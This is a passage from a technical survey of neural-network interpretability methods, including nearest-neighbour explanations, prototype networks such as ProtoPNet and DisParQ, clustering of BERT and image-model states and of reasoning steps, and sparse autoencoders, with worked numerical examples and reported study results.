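Neighbours helped people most on ImageNet but reduced their accuracy on dogs. The classifier mislabelled about two thirds of the test images, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which makes the scores less impressive than they look. Half of the classifier's mistakes were on images the researchers had subtly altered to fool it. For altered pictures of dogs, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and people tended to accept the wrong label. On unaltered pictures of dogs, weighted to match how often each kind occurs in the dataset, people with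 neighbours scored 82.88%, the best result of any method.

Among 11 machine-learning researchers who judged ImageNet pictures, the six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.67% and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but the difference is in the same direction.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested whether the closest examples are the best to show. Their 98 participants judged 36 classifications of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that Ford and Keane assumed they didn't know. Half the classifications were wrong. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours from the predicted class, and the other saw examples chosen for their closeness to the median image of that class in the areas that most affected the classifier. The query doesn't appear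 in the formula that ranks these examples, so it affects the choice only through the predicted class and any initial selection of candidates.

| | Ordinary neighbours | Typical examples of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the query | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Average distance from the class's median image | 5.55 | 4.14 |
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Time per item (seconds) | 15.68 | 12.93 |

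The group shown typical examples was more accurate and faster than the group shown the closest examples, although the typical examples were less similar to the query. Typical examples make it easier to see that a misclassified digit doesn't belong with them, whereas the closest examples may be odd in the same way as the query. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they rated the examples. The study used only clean, centred digits, so the advantage may not carry over to photographs.

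### Judging a prediction and finding a concept

Participants in both studies could do well without learning anything about how the network represents its inputs. For example, the classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' study labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The neighbours were real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Someone could reject the label just by noticing this difference between the birds, which the classifier apparently failed to use. Ford and Keane's results also suggest that the examples that best help people catch mistakes can be less faithful to the network's state for the query.

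Limiting a search to the predicted class makes neighbours even less useful for discovery. It hides any concept that links the query to inputs in other classes, and the most obvious thing the neighbours share is a label the analyst already knows.

Hanawa and colleagues tested whether neighbours share a property that the class labels leave out. They randomly merged a dataset's classes into two, so that cats and lorries, for example, might have the same label. They checked whether the nearest neighbour of a correctly classified input came from the same original class. The table shows average results for cosine similarity. In the last row, examples are compared by how each would change the network's weights in training.

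| What the search compares | Same label as the prediction (%) | Same hidden original class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Last-layer states | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| States from all hidden layers | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Effects on the weights | 99.6 | 75.3 |

Last-layer states were much better than raw inputs at finding examples with the same label, but hardly better at finding examples from the same hidden class. The last layer probably keeps mainly the information needed to predict the labels. An analyst looking for a concept the labels don't cover should therefore search earlier layers as well, even if the last layer gives the most convincing support for the prediction.

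## Prototypes that a network compares its input with

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares each input with every stored example. One widely used collection of bird pictures has about 6,000 training images, which gives about 294,000 patch states at 49 patches per image. A prototype network instead compares the input with a much smaller set of reference vectors that it learns. Like NN-kNN, it uses these comparisons to make its prediction, and it is usually a new classifier rather than an explanation of an existing one.

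### How ProtoPNet classifies a picture

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture in four steps:

1. Its image-processing layers turn the picture into a 7 × 7 grid of patch states.
2. It measures the squared distance $d$ between each patch state and each prototype, a learned vector of the same length. There are ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species. It converts each distance into a similarity, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

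$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 locations, so a typical head counts wherever it appears.
4. For each class, it multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, a patch at squared distance 0.02 has a similarity of log(1.02/0.0201) = 3.93, and one at 0.3 has a similarity of log(1.3/0.3001) = 1.47. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow had similar scores, 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If these were the only prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other, the totals would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 for Brewer's.

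Training starts with those weights, 1 and −0.5, and adjusts the prototypes and the earlier layers together. It penalises wrong answers, pictures with no patch near a prototype of their own class, and patches close to another class's prototype. At this point each prototype is only a list of numbers, so the next stage replaces it with the nearest patch state from the training pictures of its class, which gives people a patch to look at. The final stage adjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards 0, so that the network relies less on ruling species out.

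Replacing the prototypes could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the right class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, that lead must be at least nearly 14 points, so the proof covers only very clear decisions. In practice, accuracy held up fairly well. Of six versions built on different image networks, two were more accurate than the corresponding ordinary network and four were less accurate, by up to 3.5 percentage points.

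ProtoPNet needs a class label for each picture but no concept labels. The patches closest to one prototype all showed yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, although the network was trained without labels for wings or stripes. But training discourages concepts that many species share. If a prototype for one species represents a hooked beak, training penalises it for matching pictures of other hook-beaked species. An analyst is therefore more likely to find the distinguishing marks of known classes than a concept that several classes share.

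### Where the network and people disagree

*This looks like what?* (2025) gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its final step is a simple weighted sum, the sum depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of real pictures. Such an explanation works only if people also see the resemblance that the network found.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet can match a prototype to a part of an image that doesn't resemble it. In one picture, the network matched a bird-head prototype to the bird's head. After they added noise too faint for people to notice, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity. The network still identified the species correctly, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

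Patches that look alike to people can also get very different similarity scores. The researchers compressed the training pictures of half the species, which left faint artefacts. Such a difference between classes could easily arise by accident when a dataset combines several sources. When they replaced a compressed test picture with the almost identical original, its similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply. One network correctly classified 80.2% of test pictures when they were compressed like the training pictures, but only 44.8% of the originals. It had evidently learned to use the artefacts, but its explanations showed patches of birds. Compression is an unanticipated concept of the easiest grade, and an analyst who looked only at the prototypes would probably have missed it.

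Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful, and write that the explanations usually make sense to people. Researchers already knew that both kinds of noise can cause neural networks to make mistakes, but not that they could make these explanations misleading. The risk is greater in fields such as medical imaging, where people are less likely to notice an absurd match.

Two remedies helped only partly. Training one network to withstand crafted noise reduced the share of pictures in which noise could move a match from 99.5% to 34.0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training pictures of every species raised accuracy on the original pictures from 44.8% to 76.3%, about the same as for a network trained without compression. It also made the similarities less erratic, though not fully stable. Accuracy on the compressed test set fell only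 from 80.2% to 74.7%, and the earlier figure was probably too high because the network could use the compression artefacts to tell which half of the species a picture belonged to.

### Measuring what a prototype represents

A prototype can also be hard to interpret because it mixes concepts, for example by matching heads in some pictures and wings in others. A common measure of this is purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the part most common among them. If seven patches show a beak and three show a wing, the purity is 0.7. Measuring purity requires part labels, even if the network was trained without them.

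In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) report an average purity of 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.84 for PIP-Net, a later design in which classes can share prototypes. PIP-Net treats each coordinate of a patch state as a prototype and makes the coordinates compete for each patch. It first learns, without class labels, to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. PIP-Net's purity was only 0.63 when it used the same underlying image network as ProtoPNet, so part of its advantage comes from the image network.

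The ten best matches can make a prototype look more coherent than it is. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, another design with shared prototypes. One measure, consistency, is based on which parts a prototype covers across the whole test set. Consistency was low for all three networks, and for PIP-Net it was notably lower than the purity reported in its original study. A prototype often seemed to have one clear meaning in a single picture but covered several parts across the test set. Similarly, the theme of the best-matching sentences for one BERT neuron changed from one corpus to another.

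They also tested whether the highlighted region is what the prototype responds to (localisation) by adding noise to the rest of the picture. If the noise lowers a prototype's score from 4 to 3, a 25% change, the highlighted region must have left out something relevant. The highlighting was most reliable for PIP-Net and least reliable for ProtoPool, whose prototypes also overlapped most with the background.

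An explanation usually shows only a few prototypes, but many more can be active. For the bird pictures, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored more than a tenth as high as the strongest one, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. However, an average of only 14 ProtoPNet prototypes counted for or against each species, because about 99.3% of the weights connecting prototypes to species were zero.

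Schlinge and colleagues trained their own versions of the networks, which were about 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than the originals. The originals might therefore have better prototypes.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

YoursProtoP, a method by Michalski and colleagues, lets users correct PIP-Net prototypes that mix two concepts. It looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches form two dissimilar groups and shows those patches to a user. The user marks each patch as concept A, concept B or something else, without having to name either concept. The method then copies the prototype and trains one copy on each concept, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

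Fifty-four people took part in a test of this, 18 for each of three picture collections. Each person judged the ten prototypes that the program ranked as most mixed.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that users judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes that users judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on which patches belong together | 89% | 87% | 50% |
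| Agreement between users and the program | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time (minutes and seconds) | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

Users may have favoured the new prototypes because they had just chosen how to split the old ones. The low agreement on pets may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which the method can't separate in one round. When the program split ten bird prototypes automatically, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On artificial pictures of birds, though, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

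Because the earlier layers don't change, a successful split shows that the patch states already contained the difference between the two concepts, but not that the original classifier used this difference, since it had treated both kinds of patch as the same evidence.

### Learning prototypes without labels

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, learn prototypes for an existing model and don't use class, part or language labels. They use DINOv2, an image model that itself learned from unlabelled pictures, and leave its weights unchanged. Their method, also called DisParQ, describes a picture as follows:

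1. It combines the patch states from DINOv2's last four layers and enlarges the grid from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 locations.
2. It compares each location with 1,024 prototypes, which compete for it. If $d_n$ is the squared distance to prototype $n$, that prototype's share of the location is

$$A_n = \frac{e^{-d_n}}{\sum_m e^{-d_m}}$$

3. It averages each prototype's shares over the picture, corrects the averages so that a few prototypes don't dominate the whole collection, and keeps the top 16.
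4. It assigns each location to the nearest of those 16 prototypes, so every location has exactly one concept.
5. It records how each concept's region differs from the prototype, using a code called an attribute. Two wheels can therefore share a concept but have different attributes.
6. A small network called the decoder uses only the concepts, their locations and their attributes to predict the vector with which DINOv2 summarises the whole picture.

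The decoder is trained to match DINOv2's vector, with extra terms that encourage coherent regions and the use of many different prototypes. Clustering also groups states without labels, but it is usually done after training, without checking whether the groups preserve the model's output.

The following example has three prototypes and four locations, and the picture may keep two prototypes. The table gives squared distances, with shares in brackets.

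| Location | Prototype A | Prototype B | Prototype C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0.95) | 3 (0.05) | 5 (0.01) |
| 2 | 1 (0.72) | 2 (0.27) | 5 (0.01) |
| 3 | 4 (0.02) | 0 (0.94) | 3 (0.05) |
| 4 | 3 (0.09) | 2 (0.24) | 1 (0.67) |
| Average share | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Without the correction in step 3, the picture keeps A and B. Locations 1 and 2 go to A, and locations 3 and 4 go to B, although location 4 is closer to C. Something similar could happen in a complicated picture, because the limit of 16 concepts has to cover the background as well as the objects.

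The description preserves nearly all the information needed to classify pictures. A linear probe on the decoder's output classified 83.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83.4% for a probe on DINOv2's own vectors. On collections of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points. But much of this information is in the attributes, and removing them lowered a probe's accuracy by 12.2 points. Each attribute consists of 16 codes with 64 possible values, so it is much harder to interpret than a concept that people can recognise from a few pictures.

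To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove one concept, run the decoder on the rest and measure how far the score for the predicted class falls. In their examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall. This shows which concepts the decoder's output depends on, but DINOv2 computes its vector differently and may not rely on the same parts. A patch state can also contain information from elsewhere in the picture, so the region assigned to a concept may not include everything that affected that concept.

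### Finding the same part in other pictures

Pardyl and colleagues also tested DisParQ with a form of query by example in which the correct matches are known. The query is a region that people have marked as a part, such as an animal's head. They describe the region by how many of its locations belong to each concept, then rank the marked regions of all other pictures by cosine similarity to it. For example, a region with eight locations in one concept and two in another is described by (8, 2). Its cosine similarity is 1 with a smaller region described by (4, 1) and 0.47 with a region described by (2, 8).

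The table gives results for a collection with 40 kinds of part. Mean average precision reaches 100% only if every region showing the right part ranks above every region that doesn't. ProtoQuant is another prototype method. PDiscoFormer was scored on a slightly different set of regions.

| Method | Class labels used to learn concepts | Top result shows the same part (%) | Mean average precision (%) |
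|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | no | 79.7 | 30.5 |
| ProtoQuant, first stage | no | 79.2 | 22.7 |
| PIP-Net, first stage | no | 66.6 | 27.0 |
| Best sparse autoencoder | no | 58.3 | 18.1 |
| PDiscoFormer, 50 parts | yes | 71.8 | 45.9 |

DisParQ barely beats ProtoQuant on the top result but leads by more over the whole ranking. The top result can come from a picture of the same kind of animal or object, so it is weak evidence that a concept carries over to other categories. Ranking all the matching regions highly is a harder test, and DisParQ's score of 30.5% means that many of them are far down the list. PDiscoFormer scores higher on this test, probably because it has only 50 broad concepts to divide the parts among. DisParQ can divide a part more finely than the labels do, which lowers its score even if the finer concepts are real. It also sometimes groups unrelated things.

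Pardyl and colleagues then asked 120 people to judge concepts from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a sparse autoencoder built on a model trained with both pictures and text. Participants rated DisParQ's concepts as significantly more consistent. When asked to choose which of four regions in a new picture showed the same concept, they were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, compared with 25% for guessing. This is better evidence than the ratings because it shows that people could apply a concept to a new picture without needing a name for it. But they still chose the wrong region for DisParQ almost a third of the time.

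## Clustering internal states without labels

Unlike a search for neighbours, clustering doesn't need a query, so an analyst can use it without knowing which example to pick. An algorithm sorts all the states in a corpus into groups whose members lie close together, and the analyst reads each group and tries to say what its members have in common.

### K-means and Ward clustering

K-means needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It picks $k$ starting centres, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the states and their centres:

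$$\text{total} = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{h \in c} \|h - \mu_c\|^2$$

where $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$. Suppose each state is a single number, and the corpus contains 1, 2, 6, 7 and 20. With three clusters and a poor choice of starting centres, the algorithm still recovers quickly:

| Round | Centres | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 6 | {1}, {2}, {6, 7, 20} |
| 2 | 1, 2, 11 | {1}, {2, 6}, {7, 20} |
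| 3 | 1, 4, 13.5 | {1, 2}, {6, 7}, {20} |
| 4 | 1.5, 6.5, 20 | no change |

In larger problems, a poor start can leave k-means stuck with a worse clustering. Analysts therefore often run it from several starts and keep the result with the lowest total squared distance from points to their cluster centers.

Agglomerative clustering begins with every state in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Under Ward's rule, it always picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance. For clusters of $n_a$ and $n_b$ states, the cost of merging is

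$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a + n_b}\, \|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2$$

| Merger | Cost | Clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2 | ½ × 1² = 0.5 | {1, 2}, {6}, {7}, {20} |
| 6 with 7 | ½ × 1² = 0.5 | {1, 2}, {6, 7}, {20} |
| {1, 2} with {6, 7} | 1 × 5² = 25 | {1, 2, 6, 7}, {20} |
| {1, 2, 6, 7} with 20 | 0.8 × 16² = 204.8 | {1, 2, 6, 7, 20} |

The mergers form a tree, in which two clusters that merge are siblings. An analyst can cut the tree at any level, so a single run produces a grouping for every possible number of clusters.

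### Choosing the number of clusters

In the example, 2 and 7 share a cluster if there are two clusters but not if there are three. If 1 and 2 were singular nouns, 6 and 7 plural nouns and 20 a verb, both clusterings would be correct. The number of clusters determines how fine-grained the concepts are, and the analyst has to choose it.

One common guide is the "elbow", the point after which adding more clusters hardly reduces the total. Here the total falls from 230.8 with one cluster to 26 with two, 1 with three and 0.5 with four, so the elbow could be at two or three. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) tried this and another standard guide in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* and found neither reliable.

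Berger used k-means with 50 clusters on collections of between 75,000 and 250,000 word states from BERT, an average of 1,500 to 5,000 words per cluster. Three computer science students explored the clusters from a book about Scottish cathedrals. Between them they found nouns, adjectives, dates, words about religion and words for parts of buildings, though one found the display overwhelming at times. The display also shows what share of a word's occurrences fall in each cluster. If six of ten occurrences of "master" fall in a cluster of adjectives and four in a cluster of nouns, its shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so its state must depend on context.

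Using more clusters doesn't always reveal more concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into five clusters and labels each cluster using a list of concepts. With more clusters, nearly the same labels kept recurring.

### A thousand clusters from BERT

Dalvi and colleagues wanted much finer concepts than Berger's. They applied Ward clustering to about 210,000 token states from each layer of BERT and cut the tree at 1,000 clusters, an average of about 210 tokens per cluster. They chose this number to avoid producing many clusters with over 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words.

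The researchers started with 250,000 news sentences, or about 5 million tokens, but could not cluster them all because the memory that Ward clustering needs grows with the square of the number of states. It takes about 400 GB for 200,000 states, so 5 million would take about 250 TB. They therefore dropped function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This left about 4% of the tokens, so the clusters show little about how BERT represents common words.

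Three annotators judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, using the sentences the words came from. They found 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Agreement between each annotator and the final decision was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' answers helped shape that decision, so they may have agreed with one another less. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%) formed a meaningful larger group with their sibling cluster.

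A cluster counted as meaningful if its words were similar in meaning, grammar or form, which is a lenient test. Dalvi and colleagues describe no control in which annotators judged random groups of words, so the 87.1% has no baseline. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, annotators found a pattern in only 14% of random sets of sentences. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the patterns in most of the clusters are real. Clusters of fixed word vectors would be a harder control, because they might also look meaningful even though the vectors ignore context.

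The researchers also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories and counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. They found that 30% of clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. No other set of categories matched more than 10%. A cluster with 170 singular and 30 plural nouns would fail the test, because only 85% of its tokens have the same tag. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that matched one rose to 50%. The part-of-speech tags came from a classifier built on BERT, so they may share some of BERT's mistakes.

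Some of the most informative clusters divide a category that the tags treat as one. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, as in "2.4 percent", and its sibling contained those used for sums of money, as in "2.4 million dollars". In a standard tag set, both are tagged as cardinal numbers. A probe trained on those tags could score perfectly without revealing that BERT separates the two uses.

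Another cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's gender. Dalvi and colleagues take this as a sign of bias. It may well be, but these words are also all connected with homes and families, and the cluster alone can't show which shared property led to the grouping.

Clusters of words that begin a sentence appeared mainly in the last layers, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Timkey and van Schijndel found a few very large coordinates in late layers. These may explain why the clusters appeared there, since they correlate with position and can dominate Euclidean distance.

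Dalvi and colleagues did not test whether the clusters affect BERT's output. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this question in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. They clustered a classifier's internal states on its training data, found the words that mattered most to a new prediction, and used a second trained classifier to assign those words' states to clusters. When they manipulated the states to test the most important cluster, the prediction changed in up to 46% of cases. So for some predictions, the first classifier seems to use the information that defines the cluster.

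### Subclasses from a yes/no label

Clusters tend to follow whatever varies most, which in language models is often the identity of the word. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, direct the search with a single yes/no label. Their method, latent subclass learning, trains a probe to answer a question such as whether a phrase names an entity, but the probe has to reach its answer through $N$ unnamed subclasses. Each subclass $i$ has its own weights $w_i$, and the probability of a yes is

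$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{S}{1 + S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{w_i \cdot h}$$

One high score is enough for a yes, whichever subclass it comes from. The following example has three subclasses:

| Phrase | Scores | $S$ | Probability of a yes | Subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 2, 0, −1 | 8.76 | 0.90 | 1 |
| last Tuesday | −1, 2, 0 | 8.76 | 0.90 | 2 |
| the other side | −3, −3, −3 | 0.15 | 0.13 | none |

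The training labels don't distinguish people from dates, so if the probe puts them in different subclasses, the difference must come from the states. Without further constraints, the probe could put every entity in one subclass, so Michael and colleagues add a term that rewards using many subclasses and another that rewards assigning each input clearly to one. For entities in a large version of BERT, these terms raised the effective number of subclasses from 2.85 to 7.00, but lowered accuracy on the yes/no question from 96% to 88%.

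The researchers compared the subclasses with entity types that people had labelled. A score of 1 means that a type corresponds exactly to one subclass.

| Entity type | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo had a clear category for people, and BERT had one for dates. Both networks also separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones and grouped the small ones with ordinals such as "second", a distinction the labels lack. In another task, they split broad labelled roles, such as the doer of an action, into several narrower ones. Subclasses learned from BERT's fixed word vectors contained almost no information about the labelled categories, so the results depend on context.

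Michael and colleagues describe the method as having high specificity but low power. Finding a familiar category is strong evidence that it is prominent in the states, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is absent. For instance, BERT's category of people may be weaker because BERT splits rare names into pieces. The method also relies partly on detailed labels, because the researchers used the known types to choose the strength of the two extra terms.

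### Clustering pictures and parts of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cluster pieces of pictures. Their method, ACE, explains one class of an image classifier at a time:

1. It cuts each of 50 pictures of the class into 15, then 50, then 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. This gives about 7,250 segments.
2. It resizes each segment, runs it through the classifier and records its state at a late layer.
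3. It sorts the states into 25 clusters by k-means and keeps the 40 segments nearest each centre.
4. It discards clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures.
5. It ranks the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores, which measure how consistently moving towards a concept raises the score for the class.

Unlike the BERT study, this one compared clusters with random groups. Thirty people chose the more meaningful of two sets, one with four segments from a cluster and the other with four random segments from the same class. They picked the cluster 95.6% of the time. When they described it in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. In another test, people looked for the odd one out among six segments. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for human-labelled concepts.

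For basketball pictures, the most important cluster showed players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training pictures and found jerseys in 48. Few analysts would have thought to label jerseys, so this is another candidate for the easiest grade of unanticipated concept. The TCAV score adds evidence that the classifier uses it. But ACE can return what looks like the same concept several times. It found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate clusters, and Ghorbani and colleagues don't know whether the network distinguishes them or the method failed to combine them.

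Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, cluster whole pictures without class labels. For each unit in a layer, they average its activations over the picture, so that an animal's position doesn't matter, and divide by the unit's largest absolute value, so that no unit dominates because of its scale. They then use HDBSCAN, which finds densely packed regions and can leave isolated states ungrouped. It requires a minimum cluster size (they use five) but not a number of clusters. With a minimum size of two, it would probably find {1, 2} and {6, 7} in the earlier example and leave out 20.

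In a late layer of an image classifier, one pattern consisted of people holding fish. Some of the output layer's fish patterns also showed only fish held by people, as did almost all the training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. The classifier may therefore rely on the people to recognize the fish. Researchers already knew about this shortcut, so it is a useful check that clustering can find shortcuts without anyone looking for fish or hands.

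### Clustering the steps of a model's reasoning

Researchers have started to cluster the steps in the long chains of reasoning that recent language models write out before they answer. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) treated each line of a solution as a step, averaged the states of its tokens at a late layer, and grouped these averages into 200 clusters with k-means. Some clusters contained multiplications, some contained additions, and some contained lines with "wait", where the model rechecks its work.

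Minegishi and colleagues then traced each solution's path through the clusters and counted a cycle when it left a cluster and later returned. A model trained to reason at length produced about five cycles per solution, far more than the model it was built from. The number of clusters affects these counts. For example, a path through states 1, 6 and 2 returns to its first cluster if only 1 and 2 share a cluster, but not if each state has its own. With 50 or 100 clusters instead of 200, they detected cycles in more solutions, but the reasoning model still had more than the other. The comparison is therefore more reliable than the counts. Even so, longer solutions have more chances to return to a cluster, and some of the cycles in one model came from switching back and forth between languages.

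The way researchers represent a step matters as much as the number of clusters. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses only seven clusters and represents each step with 64 numbers. These measure how large the token states are along their main directions, added up over all the steps so far. The totals can't fall as a solution gets longer, so a cluster may partly reflect how late a step comes in the solution rather than what the step does.

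*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning steps form clearly separated groups in a two-dimensional plot. The researchers summarised each cluster's role by hand, describing one, for example, as evaluating the options in detail. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the points are coloured by their k-means cluster, and k-means would divide even an evenly spread cloud of points into neat regions.

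*SARL* (2026), a training method that rewards a model for the structure of its reasoning, clusters the steps of each response separately. For mathematics it uses k-means and sets the number of clusters near the square root of the number of steps, so a response with 25 steps gets five clusters. For open-ended questions, where the steps vary more, it uses HDBSCAN.

### Where clustering breaks down

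Most of these methods put each state in at most one cluster, although a state can contain several concepts. For example, if the algorithm groups athletes' names by sport, German athletes are scattered across the clusters and no cluster shows nationality. A search with several German athletes' names could still reveal nationality if the analyst compared the coordinates they share.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained very small sparse autoencoders, with 5 to 50 dictionary entries, on 430,122 sentences of model reasoning. Each sentence could belong to up to three categories. Quality improved with more categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20.

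Clustering often misses rare concepts. ACE discards them deliberately, on the grounds that grass in a single picture of a police van has little to do with police vans. If a concept appears in only 5 of the 50 pictures ACE examines, its cluster survives only if it has more than 100 segments, an average of more than 20 per picture. Bäuerle and colleagues usually worked with 1% of 1.2 million training pictures. A concept shown in 300 pictures of the full set would appear about three times in that sample, below the minimum cluster size. K-means, by contrast, can give extreme states too much influence. If it splits the earlier example into two clusters, the single state 20 takes up one, which forces {1, 2} and {6, 7} into the other.

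Results also vary with the sample. Without 20, splitting the states into two clusters would give {1, 2} and {6, 7}, so whether 2 and 6 appear to share a concept depends on an unrelated state. Bäuerle and colleagues found that larger samples generally produced more and finer patterns, and that one pattern, of night scenes, appeared in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. The filters that keep Ward clustering computationally feasible also change the sample. Dalvi and colleagues excluded words that occurred more than ten times, while Yu and colleagues excluded words that occurred fewer than five times, so the two studies would draw largely different words from the same text.

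Repeating the analysis shows how stable the clusters are. When Venhoff and colleagues trained one of their dictionaries five times from different random starts, an average of 93.3% of the categories in one run had a match in another, compared with about 30% for large sparse autoencoders. They counted two categories as matching if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. This may be too easy a test, because they also report that different categories within the same dictionary usually had cosine similarities near 1. All five runs used the same sentences, so comparing them doesn't show whether other texts would produce the same categories. They acknowledge that their categories are biased towards mathematical reasoning, although the questions came from many subjects.

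## Separating the concepts mixed in one internal state

An internal state can contain several concepts, but its neighbours mostly reflect the strongest one. Suppose a layer represents two concepts along perpendicular directions, and the query is (3, 1), with three units of the first concept and one of the second.

| Stored text | State | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Has only the first concept | (1, 0) | 0.95 |
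| Has both equally | (1, 1) | 0.89 |
| Has only the second concept | (0, 1) | 0.32 |

The text with only the first concept ranks above the text with both. To rank higher, a text would need both concepts in roughly the query's proportions, and a corpus may contain few such texts. Thousands of texts with only the first concept could fill the whole list, so the second concept would not appear in it. Subtracting the corpus mean doesn't help, because it removes what most states share rather than what is strongest in one query.

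A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates mixed concepts using a long list of concept directions learned in advance. HARP, the search agent built by Balasubramanian and Feizi, finds the strongest concept by retrieval, removes it from the query and searches again. Both methods assume that each concept has a direction and that a state is roughly a sum of a few of these directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) adds the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have coordinates by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, the concepts overlap slightly, which makes them harder to separate.

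### How an SAE divides a state

An SAE has an encoder, which converts a state into a list of strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the state from a few of them. Each entry in the list is a feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this version:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

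The encoder subtracts a learned constant vector $b$ from the state $x$ and multiplies the result by a separate set of weights for each feature, which gives that feature's strength. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder multiplies the directions of the remaining features by their strengths and adds them up. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and $b$ to make the rebuilt state $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. A feature "fires" on a token if its strength there is above zero.

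For example, let $k = 2$ and $b = 0$, and let the state be $3u_1 + u_2$, where $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$. Both directions have length 1, and their inner product is 0.5. The state is then $(3.5, 0.87)$.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder result | Strength after the top-k rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u_1$ = (1, 0) | (1, −0.58) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | $u_2$ = (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1.15) | 1 | 1 |
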